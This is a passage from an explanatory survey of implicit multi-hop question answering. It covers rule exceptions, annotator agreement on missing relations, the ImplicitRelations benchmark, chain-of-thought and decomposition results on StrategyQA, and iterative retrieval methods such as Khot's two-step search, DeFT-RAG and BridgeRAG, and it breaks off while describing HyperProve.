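A solver can find two true facts, join them sensibly and still get a wrong answer, because many composition rules have exceptions. *Post-Pruning vs. Early Stopping* (2026), a study of programs that learn such rules from knowledge graphs, gives the example of a rule that if a person lives in a country and a language is spoken there, the person speaks that language. Belgium has three official languages, so the rule would imply that every resident speaks all three.

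Programs that learn rules therefore give each one a score. One of them, AMIE, assumes that if a graph lists any language for a person, it lists all the languages that person speaks. A language missing from the list then counts against the rule. If the graph lists no languages for someone, that person counts neither for nor against it. The score is

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{\text{predictions that the graph confirms}}{\text{predictions that the graph confirms or contradicts}}$$

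For example, suppose the rule makes 100 predictions about which languages people speak. The graph confirms 60, contradicts 20, and lists no languages for the people in the other 20. The confidence excludes those last 20, so it is 60/80, or 0.75.

Ho and colleagues started from AMIE's results and checked the rules by hand, but some rules they kept have exceptions. Under one rule, the mother of a man's child is his wife. Under another, a person studied wherever their doctoral advisor works, which can fail if the advisor has worked at several universities. Ho and colleagues handled such exceptions by checking each conclusion against Wikidata before using it in a question. Someone building a dataset can do this because they can look up the answer, but a solver who needs the rule to find the answer has nothing to check it against.

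Exceptions matter even more when people write the questions freely. *Better Retrieval May Not Lead to Better Question Answering* (Liang, Khot and colleagues, 2022) discusses a StrategyQA question: "Are more people today related to Genghis Khan than Julius Caesar?" The recorded decomposition is to find how many children each man had and check whether Genghis Khan had more. The unstated rule is that a person who had more children has more descendants today. Liang and colleagues call this knowledge "neither obvious nor definite" and point out that someone born much earlier could have more descendants today despite having fewer children.

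This exception applies to the question itself. Caesar was born more than 1,200 years before Genghis Khan, so any descendants he had would have had some 40 extra generations to multiply, and counting children can't settle the question. It might be better to ask whether each family line survived. Caesar's daughter Julia left no surviving children, and Caesarion, his son with Cleopatra, died at 17 with no known children. The answer "yes" is probably correct, but the survival of a family line appears in neither the question nor its recorded decomposition.

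Whether a rule holds can also depend on the things it links. Jhamtani and Clark replaced the repeated nouns in pairs of facts with letters, which left patterns such as "X contains Y, and Z are in X, so Z are in Y". Workers accepted the argument that cells contain nuclei and proteins are in cells, so proteins are in nuclei. Although the relations are the same, they rejected the argument that smog contains ozone and particulates are in smog, so particulates are in ozone.

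Jhamtani and Clark then trained one model to judge the reasoning from the full sentences and another to judge it from the patterns alone. The second did almost as well, with an F1 score of 0.62 against 0.64. (F1 combines how many valid cases a model finds with how often it is right when it calls a case valid, and 1 is perfect.) Relations therefore carry much of the information these models could use, although neither model was very accurate. Jhamtani and Clark examined 100 of the pattern-only model's errors and attributed roughly 40% to 45% to patterns that hold for some things but not others.

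### Why people still agree on the steps

People mostly choose the same steps when they decompose a question, which suggests that the wording does not leave the steps entirely open. Geva and colleagues had two workers decompose each of 50 StrategyQA questions. The two workers followed the same reasoning on 44 questions and different reasoning on five. On the remaining question, one worker wrote an explicit decomposition.

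This is weaker evidence than it seems, because both workers saw the facts that the question's author had in mind. People may accept reasoning they are shown even if they would be unlikely to think of it themselves. De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues (2026) found a difference of this kind in *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information*, when they asked people to review what two language models had inferred from 30 short texts. People agreed with most of the models' inferences but also added many of their own.

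Katz and colleagues provide better evidence. They had several annotators name the missing relations in questions and claims from three datasets, then examined 20 examples from each. In 76% of the 60 examples, the annotators gave the same relations or differed only in wording, such as "cost" and "average price". In the rest, the annotators found different ways to reach the answer.

| Dataset | Annotators per example | What they saw besides the question or claim | Same reasoning |
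|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 3 | The author's facts and the full decomposition | 85% |
| CREAK | 5 | An explanation of why the claim is true or false | 65% |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | 5 | Nothing | 80% |

StrategyQA's high agreement is unsurprising, since it had only three annotators and they saw the decomposition. The CommonsenseQA 2.0 result is more impressive because five people with no extra help used the same reasoning in 16 of 20 examples. The sample is small, though, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. One claim in that dataset is that a cello player cannot join a marching band. The recorded missing relation is the cello's playing posture, but the claim mentions neither sitting nor standing.

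Experts also tended to find StrategyQA's recorded steps without help. When Geva and colleagues answered 100 of the questions, their reasoning matched the recorded decomposition on 86. They could reveal the decomposition, but did so for only 14 questions. Even if all 14 were matches, their reasoning matched on at least 72 of the other 86, or about 84%. They had designed the dataset, however, so they knew what sort of reasoning to look for.

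People often agree on the missing relations because they bring similar knowledge to the question. They know that Aristotle lived long ago and that laptops are recent, so they quickly think of dates. Someone who had never heard of Aristotle could understand the grammar and still have no reason to think of dates. Katz and colleagues found that a language model could name about a fifth to a third of the missing relations when given only the things mentioned in a question, without the rest of the sentence.

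Linguists have studied this reliance on the reader more generally, and Katz and colleagues present their work as part of a wider study of what people leave unstated. De Santis and colleagues distinguish what a text says from what a reader can infer from it, drawing on the semiotician Umberto Eco's view that author and reader create a text's meaning together. In their experiments, people drew inferences more freely than the models did from texts about social situations, but became more cautious with shorter, factual texts.

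No method that uses only a question's words and grammar can find the right steps for every implicit question, because questions with the same structure can need different steps, and so can a single question asked of two different sources. The wording still gives the solver a starting point and a relation to establish, which rules out most chains of facts, and it sometimes names a relation close to one of the missing ones. People who know the subject usually choose the same missing steps, so the choice is not arbitrary. To make the same choice, a program needs knowledge of the things in the question and some idea of what its source contains.

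## Can models name the missing relations, and does naming them help?

By 2022, a language model could name roughly half of the missing relations in a set of implicit questions. Giving the same model the correct relations did not help it answer, so Katz and colleagues suggested that planning the steps was not the main difficulty. Their evidence shows only that naming the relations, without supplying any facts, did not help this model. Models have since become much better at answering implicit questions, and the strongest ones gain little from having the steps spelled out.

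### The ImplicitRelations test

Katz and colleagues built the ImplicitRelations test to separate finding the steps from carrying them out. It contains 615 questions and claims, about 200 each from StrategyQA, CREAK and CommonsenseQA 2.0. The CREAK items are true-or-false claims about named people and things, and the CommonsenseQA 2.0 items are questions and claims about general common sense.

The correct response to each item is a list of pairs, each made up of a concept copied from the question and a missing relation. One StrategyQA question is "Did the 40th president of the United States forward lolcats to his friends?" (Lolcats are captioned pictures of cats.) The question's pairs are (40th president of the United States, year of death) and (lolcats, year of creation).

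These pairs list what to look up but omit the final step of comparing the two years, so they are not a full decomposition. They also suit comparisons better than chains. For the wind question, the first hop could be the pair (differential heating of air, what it produces). But the second hop starts from wind, and no words in the question refer to wind, so the format has no place for it.

Scoring is harder than it looks, because a model may name the right relation in different words. For a question about whether Rupert Murdoch's university is older than the United States, the annotated relation was "year founded" and the model wrote "date of founding". The scoring program handles this in three steps:

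1. It matches each concept the model gave with an annotated concept that has nearly the same spelling.
2. It converts the two relation phrases into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that come out similar for phrases with similar meanings, and computes how similar they are.
3. It counts the annotated relation as covered if the similarity is above 0.51.

Relation coverage is the share of annotated relations that the model covered. Since several people annotated each question, the program keeps the best score:

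$$\text{coverage} = \max_i \; \frac{\text{number of relations in } G_i \text{ with similarity above } 0.51}{\text{number of relations in } G_i}$$

where $G_i$ is the list of pairs from annotator $i$. A relation whose concept the model did not mention has a similarity of 0.

For the CREAK claim "People celebrate Cinco de Mayo before summer starts," one annotator listed the pairs (Cinco de Mayo, date) and (summer, starting date), but the model gave only (Cinco de Mayo, date). The first relation matches exactly, so its similarity is 1 and it counts as covered. The second is missing and scores 0, so the model's coverage against this annotator is 1/2. If another annotator had listed only the date of the festival, perhaps because everyone knows when summer starts, the model's coverage against that annotator would have been 1.

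Katz and colleagues chose the cutoff of 0.51 after judging 100 predictions by hand. At that cutoff, the program accepted 5% of the relations that were different and rejected 12% of those that were equivalent. They also scored 50 StrategyQA questions by hand and got 0.60, compared with 0.53 from the program, so the automatic score is slightly strict.

### What GPT-3 could name

The main model in the experiment was text-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with an estimated 175 billion parameters. Its prompt contained 16 solved examples followed by the new question. As a baseline, Katz and colleagues replaced each question with a list of its annotated concepts.

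| Dataset | Coverage with the whole question | Coverage with the concepts only |
|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| CREAK | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | 0.59 | 0.19 |

The baseline measures how well a model can guess the relations from only the things a question mentions. Someone who sees only "regulation game of basketball" and "Eric Clapton" might guess that the number of players matters, but would have less reason to think of the number of Clapton's children. Given the full question, which asks whether his children could play a game among themselves, the model named both relations. Across the three datasets, the model scored 21 to 40 percentage points higher with the full question than in the baseline, even though the baseline was told which concepts mattered.

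The model could also have copied relations from the solved examples. To check, Katz and colleagues chose examples whose relations differed from those the new question needed. Coverage on StrategyQA fell only from 0.52 to 0.46, and on CREAK it did not fall. The model almost never copied a relation from these examples.

Larger models did better, but the gains levelled off. On StrategyQA, coverage was 0.21 for a GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters, 0.37 with 1.3 billion, 0.42 with 6.7 billion and 0.43 with 175 billion. A change in training helped more than that last 26-fold increase in size. The model text-davinci-002, which is as large as the biggest of these but was trained differently, reached 0.52 on the same questions.

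Some of the model's misses were clear failures to plan. When asked whether blue is the most expensive color in the world, it proposed looking up the "color" of blue and the "color" of the most expensive color, while the annotators wanted the cost of the pigments.

Other answers that differ from the annotation look reasonable. For the claim that Formula One competitors know how to drive, the annotated relation is the type of sport, but the model proposed the skills required, which is arguably more direct. The program would probably count that answer as a miss unless another annotator had the same idea.

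### Why the relations did not raise accuracy

Katz and colleagues then had the model answer the questions under three conditions. It received only the question, wrote out its own relations before answering, or received the annotated relations. They ran each condition seven times, with different solved examples in the prompt each time.

The annotated relations did not improve accuracy on any of the three datasets. The model's own relations raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA 2.0 by 4.5%, a handful of the 100 test questions, but made no significant difference on StrategyQA or CREAK. It's odd that the model's own relations helped on CommonsenseQA 2.0 when the annotated ones didn't. A model may tend to name relations whose values it knows, or the gain may be specific to those 100 questions, which stayed the same in all seven runs.

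A model was also about as likely to answer correctly whether or not it named the right relations. The correlation between coverage and answering correctly was 0.03 on StrategyQA, −0.02 on CommonsenseQA 2.0 and 0.06 on CREAK.

Several features of the experiment would hide a benefit from good planning, so its results don't show that planning matters little. The most important is that the prompt contained no facts. An instruction to consider the year when lolcats appeared does not supply the year. The model still has to recall that Ronald Reagan, the 40th president, died in 2004 and that lolcats became popular a few years later. If it could not recall one of those dates, even a good plan would not have helped. It also has to compare the two dates, a step the pairs leave out.

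The answers were also only true or false, so a model with no idea would be right half the time. Suppose a model can work out the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is

$$k + \frac{1-k}{2} = \frac{1+k}{2}$$

If better planning raises $k$ from 0.30 to 0.40, accuracy rises only from 0.65 to 0.70, because guessing halves the effect of any improvement on accuracy. The model could also already name about half of the relations by itself, and on those questions the annotated relations added little new information.

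The correlations also rely on coverage, which is a noisy measure of planning because valid routes that no annotator had thought of counted as misses. With 100 test questions per dataset, the 95% confidence interval around each correlation extends about 0.2 in either direction, so a weak connection could have gone unnoticed.

A large benefit should still have shown up in at least one of the three datasets. The results are good evidence that text-davinci-002 needed more than the names of the relations, but they don't show how much a plan would help a model that also has the facts.

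### Supplying the facts as well

In an earlier experiment, Geva and colleagues tested RoBERTa, a much smaller language model from 2019, after training it further on related question sets and on StrategyQA. In some versions, they supplied the facts by giving it the Wikipedia paragraphs that workers had matched to each step of the decomposition.

| What the model received | Accuracy on StrategyQA |
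|---|---|
| The question alone | 63.6% |
| The question and the matched paragraphs | 70.7% |
| The matched paragraphs and the last step, with answers to earlier steps filled in | 72.0% |
| The matched paragraphs and the last step, without those answers | 65.2% |

Always giving the more common answer would score 53.9%. Adding the paragraphs raised the model's score by about 7 points over the question alone. Adding the decomposition raised it by only 1.3 points more, or about six of the 490 test questions.

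The last row shows that the steps help little without their results. The final step of the question about melting a car battery is "Can a microwave's temperature reach at least #3?", where #3 stands for the melting point of the battery's material. Without that number, the model has to work out from the paragraphs what #3 refers to, and it would have done better with the original question. GPT-3 had a similar problem when it received relations without facts.

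The 1.3 points probably understate the value of planning, though. Workers found the paragraphs by following the decomposition, so the paragraphs already reveal much of the plan. A model given one passage with the date of Aristotle's death and another with the date of the first laptops doesn't have to think of comparing dates. The answers to the earlier steps also came from another model, and some were presumably wrong, which would have reduced the benefit of the decomposition.

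A system without this help has to find the paragraphs itself. When Geva and colleagues used the human-written steps as search queries, accuracy was 62.0%, no better than with the question alone. The searches missed most of the matched paragraphs even with the correct steps, so this result reflects the search method more than the plan.

*When Do Decompositions Help for Machine Reading?* (Wei, Lawrie and colleagues, 2023) studies the case where the model already has the text it needs. It uses BREAK's human-written decompositions of questions from HotpotQA and from DROP, a dataset about counting and arithmetic in passages. It compares seven ways of using the decompositions, across five models, with training a model to answer the original question.

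With the full training data, none of the seven ways of using decompositions reliably beat ordinary training. For example, Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, got 59.9% of HotpotQA answers exactly right without decompositions and between 53.8% and 58.7% with them. Decompositions helped only when training examples were scarce. Models that answered the sub-questions one at a time, with no training on HotpotQA, did better than models trained on a small number of the original questions. The trained models caught up after somewhere between 100 and 1,000 examples, depending on the model.

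The results are poor partly because an early mistake can spoil every later step. One HotpotQA question is whether Deerhunter and Nine Lashes are both American Christian rock bands. The model wrongly classified Deerhunter as one, correctly classified Nine Lashes as one, and combined the two answers into a wrong "yes". Wei and colleagues traced 40% of a sample of 50 errors to mistakes carried over from earlier steps. Another 42% were counted as errors only because the dataset didn't accept a valid form of the answer, such as "Kevin Pollak" for "Kevin Elliot Pollak".

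This study can't show whether decompositions help with implicit questions, because BREAK's decompositions add little information that isn't already in a HotpotQA question. A decomposition of an implicit question, by contrast, would add the missing relations.

Planning was an obstacle for small models of that period. Geva and colleagues trained one to write decompositions and gave it the question "Can a lifeboat rescue people in the Hooke Sea?" It generated steps to find the depth of the sea, find how deep a lifeboat can dive, and compare the two. Lifeboats don't dive, so the model had learned to write well-formed steps but not to recognize when a strategy applies.

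People rarely have this trouble. When StrategyQA's creators answered 100 of its questions with access to Wikipedia, they got 87% right. They attributed their failures to not finding the evidence (10% of the questions) and to ambiguous questions (3%), and none to choosing the wrong steps.

### How chain of thought changed the scores

In a chain of thought, a model can name a relation and then write out the fact it recalls and the conclusion it draws, both of which the relation pairs left out. For the lolcats question, it might write that Reagan died in 2004, that lolcats became popular later, and that the answer is therefore no.

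*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) introduced showing a model a few questions with written-out reasoning so that it would reason in the same way. With this method, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, answered 75.6% of StrategyQA questions correctly, compared with the previous single-model best of 69.4%. The method improved on ordinary prompting for PaLM but not for GPT-3, which fits the finding that GPT-3 also gained nothing from writing out relations on StrategyQA.

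In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) asked 14 models to answer StrategyQA questions both directly and with a chain of thought. The table shows the results for six of these models when the prompt included no solved examples.

| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 55.8% | 66.1% | +10.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 65.0% | 73.4% | +8.4 |
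| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.3% | 80.1% | +3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.8% | 85.3% | +1.5 |
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 84.5% | −1.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 75.2% | 72.5% | −2.7 |

Chain of thought improved the StrategyQA scores of 11 of the 14 models, and the average gain across all 14 was about 4 points. That is small compared with its effect on arithmetic. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it raised GPT-4o's score from 58.8% to 95.8%. The models that already did well on StrategyQA without it tended to gain least. For the top three, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B, the scores with and without chain of thought were less than 3 points apart.

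Even the larger gains may not all come from better reasoning. When Sprague and colleagues added solved examples to the prompt, Mistral 7B scored 72.0% with direct answers and 70.7% with a chain of thought, so its 10-point gain from chain of thought disappeared. The examples may have shown it what kind of answer to give. This explanation doesn't fit every model, because Llama 3.1 8B gained more from chain of thought with examples than without them.

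We also can't tell from these scores which part of the written reasoning helped. A chain of thought might help a model choose the steps, recall the facts or combine them. For mathematics and formal logic, Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution (doing the calculations) and found that most of the benefit came from execution. Implicit questions often end in a simple comparison that takes little execution, which may be why the gains are small.

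With solved examples and a chain of thought, Llama 3.1 70B reached 87.1% on StrategyQA without looking anything up, the same accuracy as the dataset's creators. StrategyQA has been public since 2021, so newer models may have been trained on some of its answers. The dataset also leaves limited room for further progress, because experts who reviewed 100 of its recorded answers agreed with 94, disagreed with 2, and found the other 4 ambiguous or impossible to confirm.

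Much stronger models have appeared since 2024, but newer papers don't always report StrategyQA accuracy in a comparable way. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) scores models on six measures of their behavior. On StrategyQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.778 across the six and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.716. But Phi-2, a small model from 2023, averaged 0.682, well above Llama 3.1 70B at 0.568. The average evidently measures something other than accuracy, since Llama 3.1 70B answers about 85% of the questions correctly in the tests by Sprague and colleagues.

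### Do newer models need to be given the steps?

The most thorough recent test, *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), gave nine models correct, hand-checked decompositions of 1,433 questions from six datasets. The models had to answer from memory. In one version, a model received all the steps at once. In another, it answered each step as a separate question, without seeing the original question or the other steps.

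The table averages their results over the six datasets, giving each dataset equal weight.

| Model | Direct accuracy | Change with all steps at once | Change with one step at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32.1% | +11.0 | +12.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.2% | +11.5 | +11.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | +0.6 | −3.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.6% | +0.3 | −3.7 |

The decompositions helped the two older open models a great deal but barely helped the two stronger ones. Answering one step at a time made the stronger models worse, perhaps because each answer depended on the previous one and the model could no longer check its answers against the original question.

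Solved examples may account for part of the open models' gain, since the prompt with all the steps included them and the direct prompt had only instructions. But the version with one step at a time helped these models about as much, so the examples are unlikely to explain the whole gain.

The stronger models' "direct" answers also need careful interpretation, because GPT-5.1 ran with its reasoning setting at medium and could work through the question before answering. The comparison is therefore between steps that people had checked and steps that the model could devise itself, and the model's own steps seem to have been good enough. Madhwal and colleagues similarly suggest that the strongest models have already learned the necessary chains of reasoning.

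These models more often lacked knowledge. Madhwal and colleagues analyzed cases where a strong model's direct answer differed from the answer it reached through the steps, and both answers were wrong in 67% of them. A correct plan can't supply a fact that the model never learned, which is also the most likely reason that relation names didn't help GPT-3.

Decompositions were still useful as a check. If the model's direct answer differs from the one it reaches through decomposition, the direct answer is more likely to be wrong, so the system can reply "I don't know". On HotpotQA, this method identified GPT-5.1's wrong answers with an F1 score of 0.70, compared with 0.51 for asking the model whether it was sure. The check fails when the model makes the same mistake both times.

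These findings apply only partly to implicit questions. The six datasets include HotpotQA and MuSiQue, whose questions mostly state their relations, but not StrategyQA or QASC. A strong model gains little from a decomposition when the question already contains the steps, but a correct decomposition could help more on implicit questions, which leave more for the model to work out.

The same limit applies to evidence that models now write good decompositions. *Rethinking Decomposition* (2026) examines systems that turn questions into database queries. GPT-4.1 mini split 82 questions into 258 sub-questions, and annotators judged 250 of them (96.9%) to be relevant and logically correct steps. All the steps were valid for 76 of the 82 questions. But the annotators judged each step separately, so their ratings don't measure whether the steps were complete or in the right order. A database also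 makes planning easier, because the names of its tables and columns show which relations are available. Wikipedia has no such list for questions like whether Aristotle used a laptop.

*Benchmarking Chinese Commonsense Reasoning with a Multi-hop Reasoning Perspective* (2025) comes closer to the problem of implicit questions. It tests models on whole commonsense questions and, separately, on the sub-questions behind them. Qwen3 models can answer with or without writing out their reasoning first. Their accuracy on the sub-questions was about the same either way, but they did significantly better on the whole questions when they reasoned first.

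Missing facts can't explain this difference, because the models had about as many of the needed facts in either mode. Without written reasoning, they either failed to identify the right sub-questions or failed to combine the answers. The benchmark's creators favor the second explanation, but their comparison fits both. Giving the models the sub-questions without the answers would help to separate the two, because the models would no longer need to plan but would still have to answer the sub-questions and combine the answers.

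## Why does retrieval miss the second fact, and what repairs it?

Most search methods rank texts by how closely they match the question. The first fact in a chain usually matches well because it is about something the question mentions. The second fact is about the bridge concept, which the question leaves out, so it often ranks too low for the system to read it. The usual repair is to search again using the first fact. This works best when the new search also specifies what to look for about the bridge, but an implicit question doesn't state that information.

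### Matching questions to texts

The simplest kind of search counts shared words. A text $p$ earns a score for a question $q$ by adding up the weights of the words that appear in both:

$$\text{score}(q, p) = \sum_{w \,\in\, q \cap p} \text{weight}(w)$$

Rare words have larger weights, so sharing "antigen" counts for more than sharing "cell". BM25, the standard method of this kind, also adjusts for how often a word occurs and how long the text is.

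A newer kind of search compares embeddings, usually by the cosine of the angle between them. It can match "harnessed" with "used", but it still measures how much a text resembles the question.

In the wind example, the first fact ("Differential heating of air produces wind") shares three content words with the question, while the second ("Wind is used for producing electricity") shares none. Adding the correct option, "electricity production", to the query helps a little, but many sentences in a large science collection mention producing electricity.

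Khot and colleagues counted the content words that each needed fact in QASC shares with the question and its correct answer together. The seed fact shared 3.17 words on average, and the fact that the worker had searched for shared 1.98. In 82.5% of the questions, at least one of the two facts shared fewer than three words. In 96.3%, at least one shared fewer than four. (Their main text gives 96% for fewer than three words, but the detailed figures in their appendix attach that number to fewer than four.)

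Two shared words do little to narrow a search through 17 million sentences. Searching with embeddings would depend less on exact wording, but Khot and colleagues warn that it also greatly increases the number of sentences that might be relevant.

### Searching twice

Khot and colleagues designed a search that uses each fact it finds to look for a partner. It works as follows:

1. Search with the question and one answer option together, and keep the 20 best facts.
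2. For each fact, list its new words, which are those not in the query. Also list the query's uncovered words, which are those not in the fact.
3. Search for facts that contain at least one new word and at least one uncovered word, and keep the best four.
4. Discard any pair of facts that does not share words with both the question and the answer option.
5. Rank the remaining pairs by the sum of their two search scores, and keep the top ten distinct facts.

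If $Q$ is the set of content words in the query and $f_1$ is the set in the first fact, then the second fact $f_2$ must satisfy

$$f_2 \cap (f_1 \setminus Q) \neq \varnothing \quad\text{and}\quad f_2 \cap (Q \setminus f_1) \neq \varnothing$$

where $A \setminus B$ means the words in $A$ that are not in $B$. The table follows the search for "What can trigger immune response?" with the option "transplanted organs".

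| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Words in the query | trigger, immune, response, transplanted, organs |
| First fact | "Anything that can trigger an immune response is called an antigen" |
| New word | antigen |
| Uncovered words | transplanted, organs |
| Second fact | "Antigens are found on cancer cells and the cells of transplanted organs" |

The program treats every new word as a possible bridge, without first identifying "antigens" as the right one, and uses the second search to find which words lead to a useful fact. It doesn't search for a relation either, and finds "found on" only because the sentence containing that phrase also contains "antigens" and "organs".

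The share of questions with both needed facts in the top ten rose from 2.9% with one search to 44.4% with two. The share with at least one of the facts in the top ten rose from 42.0% to 69.9%.

The 2.9% probably understates how well ordinary search works. In the one-step version, each fact had to share words with both the question and the answer. Neither fact about antigens does, since the first shares no words with the answer, "transplanted organs", and the second shares none with the question. An ordinary search without this requirement could have kept both.

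The second search also improved the answers. BERT, a language model from 2018, answered 53.2% of the eight-option test questions correctly when it read the results of one search and 67.0% when it read the results of two. People scored 93%.

A larger collection removed most of this advantage. When Khot and colleagues added 14 million more sentences, accuracy with one search rose to 57.0%, while accuracy with two fell to 58.3%. They suggest that a larger collection is more likely to contain a single fact that answers the question, but that its extra noise misdirects the second search. Every irrelevant fact in the first set of results adds new words, and the program searches for those too.

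### When there are no answer options

The two-step search depends heavily on the answer options, because it uses them as possible endpoints for the chain. The correct option is unknown, so the system has to try all eight. Each option takes one first search and up to 20 second searches, for a total of up to 168 searches per question.

Without the options, the immune question has only three content words: "trigger", "immune" and "response". The first fact covers all three, so no uncovered words are left to guide the second search. The program could search for anything about antigens, but most results would be about vaccines, blood types or pollen.

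The open version of the wind question is only slightly better. The first fact leaves only "harnessed" uncovered. A search for "wind" and "harnessed" would miss the sentence that says wind "is used for" producing electricity, although it might find another sentence with the same meaning.

The answers to StrategyQA's questions are "yes" or "no", which are useless as search terms. Geva and colleagues tested whether a decomposition could guide the search instead. They used BM25 and measured the share of the needed paragraphs that appeared in the top ten results. Three workers had each chosen a set of paragraphs for every question, and the results were scored against whichever set they matched best.

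| Who searched, and with what | Share of needed paragraphs found |
|---|---|
| BM25, with the question | 0.174 |
| BM25, with steps written by a model | 0.195 |
| BM25, with steps written by people | 0.282 |
| Experts, with the question | 0.513 |
| Experts, with the question and the steps written by people | 0.586 |

The human-written steps name the missing relations and raised recall by about 60% compared with the question alone. The model's steps helped much less, probably because they often followed the wrong strategy, as in the diving lifeboat example.

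Even with good steps, BM25 missed more than 70% of the paragraphs. Geva and colleagues examined the results for 50 steps and found that most failures came from shallow word matching, such as not recognizing synonyms. In other cases, the query lacked an important name because the step contained a placeholder. For the car battery question, one step is about what type of material "#1" is made of, and "#1" is useless as a search term until the answer to the previous step replaces it.

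The experts' scores show that 1.0 is not a realistic target. Different paragraphs can support the same step, and the paragraphs that two workers chose for a step had an average overlap of 0.43, where 1 means identical choices. BM25 with human-written steps found about half as much as experts who had the same steps.

Later systems narrowed this gap. Liang and colleagues built a search that decomposes the question, retrieves paragraphs, then re-ranks them. Its recall was 0.457, compared with 0.221 for the original method on the same test questions.

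### More evidence, same accuracy

Finding more of the needed paragraphs doesn't necessarily lead to better answers. Liang and colleagues tested this by taking the needed paragraphs for each question and randomly replacing some of them with unneeded paragraphs that a search had ranked highly. They then trained and tested UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, at five levels of recall from 0.2 to 1.0.

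| Questions | Score at recall 0.2 | Score at recall 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA (accuracy) | 63% | 66% |
| HotpotQA, yes/no only (accuracy) | 70.9% | 79.8% |
| HotpotQA, answers copied from the text (F1) | about 0.3 | about 0.7 |

With five times as much of the evidence, the model's accuracy on StrategyQA rose by only 3 percentage points, or about seven of the 229 test questions. The difference was not statistically significant.

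Guessing on yes/no questions explains only part of this result, since accuracy on HotpotQA's yes/no questions rose by about 9 points. The larger problem was that the model had not learned to use StrategyQA's evidence. It did almost as well with only irrelevant paragraphs as with the right ones. Liang and colleagues could not explain why it relied so much on irrelevant paragraphs.

Even the right paragraphs were hard to use, for several reasons. One question asks whether a dog would respond to a bell before a grey seal. The paragraph about seals describes their hearing in air as weaker than that of many land mammals, and the one about dogs describes the range of frequencies they hear. Neither compares the two animals, so the model has to infer that seals hear poorly in air and dogs hear well. Another question depends on the number of commas in a written-out billion, which the model has to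 count even if retrieval finds a paragraph containing the number.

Liang and colleagues conclude that researchers should first improve how models use the right paragraphs. That advice suited the models of 2022 but may not suit current ones. The best models of 2024 already answered most StrategyQA questions from memory, so better retrieval may add little for a different reason.

Stronger models can also fail to benefit from more evidence. *DeFT-RAG* (Kang and Li, 2026) gave GPT-4o mini the search results for 92 MuSiQue questions that a single search could answer. Going from five passages to ten raised the share of questions with all the needed passages from 62% to 88%, but accuracy rose only from 62.0% to 63.0%. Removing the unneeded passages from the ten raised accuracy to 79.3%. The search had already found most of the evidence, but the unneeded passages made it harder for the model to use.

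### Carrying the first answer into the next search

Recent systems search for the second fact only after finding the first. An ordinary search scores a candidate text $c$ with $s(q, c)$, judging it only against the question $q$. According to *BRIDGERAG* (Bacellar, 2026), a search for the second fact should instead use $s(q, b, c)$, where $b$ is the passage about the bridge that the first search found.

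For example, the answer to "Who is the spouse of the actor who played the Terminator?" is in a passage about Maria Shriver. That passage doesn't mention the Terminator, so a model that compares it only with the question ranks a passage about the film higher. Once the model is also given a passage about Arnold Schwarzenegger, it can identify the Shriver passage, which describes her as his wife, as relevant.

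Kang and Li show how much a single search can miss on longer chains. In one of their examples, the question is where Greyhound buses leave from in the city where the performer of *Darlings* formed. *Darlings* is an album by Kevin Drew, who formed the band Broken Social Scene in Toronto, where the buses leave from the Toronto Coach Terminal. A search with the question returns passages about greyhound dogs, a model of Greyhound coach and a person named Darling.

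DeFT-RAG uses a language model to write one sub-question at a time, based on the original question and the answers found so far. Each sub-question must name everything it asks about. After finding Toronto, the system can generate a sub-question about where Greyhound buses leave from in Toronto, and that wording closely resembles the passage it needs. A smaller model removes irrelevant passages and determines when the answers are sufficient.

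The table gives the share of MuSiQue questions for which the language model received every needed passage. Self-Ask is an earlier method in which a model also generates follow-up questions and searches for the answers.

| Method | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops | Words of text per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search with the question | 46% | 7% | 1% | 870 |
| Self-Ask | 83% | 41% | 14% | 2,590 |
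| DeFT-RAG | 76% | 46% | 18% | 390 |

Most of the improvement on three-hop questions came from searching repeatedly, since Self-Ask had already reached 41%. DeFT-RAG's main advantage is that it gives the model far less text to read, which should reduce distraction. Over all 1,000 MuSiQue questions, DeFT-RAG answered 62.9% correctly with GPT-4o mini, compared with 41.2% for a single search.

BridgeRAG, Bacellar's system, takes the passage most similar to the question as the bridge passage. A language model uses this passage and the question to write three new searches and pick out two things to search for, such as Schwarzenegger and his spouse. The system collects up to 20 candidates, and the model scores each one given the question and the bridge passage.

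On MuSiQue, the top five results contained 81.5% of the needed passages on average, compared with 78.3% for the best earlier method in the comparison. These figures are not comparable with those in the table, because a system that found exactly one of two needed passages for every question would score 50% by Bacellar's measure and 0% by Kang and Li's.

Bacellar also had the model score the same candidates with and without the bridge passage. Including it raised recall by 0.9 percentage points on 2WikiMultihopQA and by about half a point on MuSiQue, where the gain was not statistically significant. But these tests understate the value of the first fact, because the model had already used the bridge passage to write the searches that produced the candidates. Even without scoring by the model, those candidates gave a recall of 79.4% on MuSiQue, better than the earlier method.

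Nguyen Phu, Nguyen Quang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperProve*, carry forward both the answer to each step and the facts that support it. They first break the collection into short factual statements and link statements that share a thing or come from the same document. A language model splits the question into sub-questions and inserts each answer into the next one. The next search then starts from two groups of statements, with up to ten in each:

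- statements that mention the previous answer or the things in its supporting facts
- new matches for the rewritten sub-question, which give the search a way out if the previous answer was wrong

From these starting points, the system follows a random walk, which moves repeatedly from one linked statement to another. The probabilities for each move come from

$$M = \tfrac{1}{2}\, T_{\text{links}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, T_{\text{question}}$$

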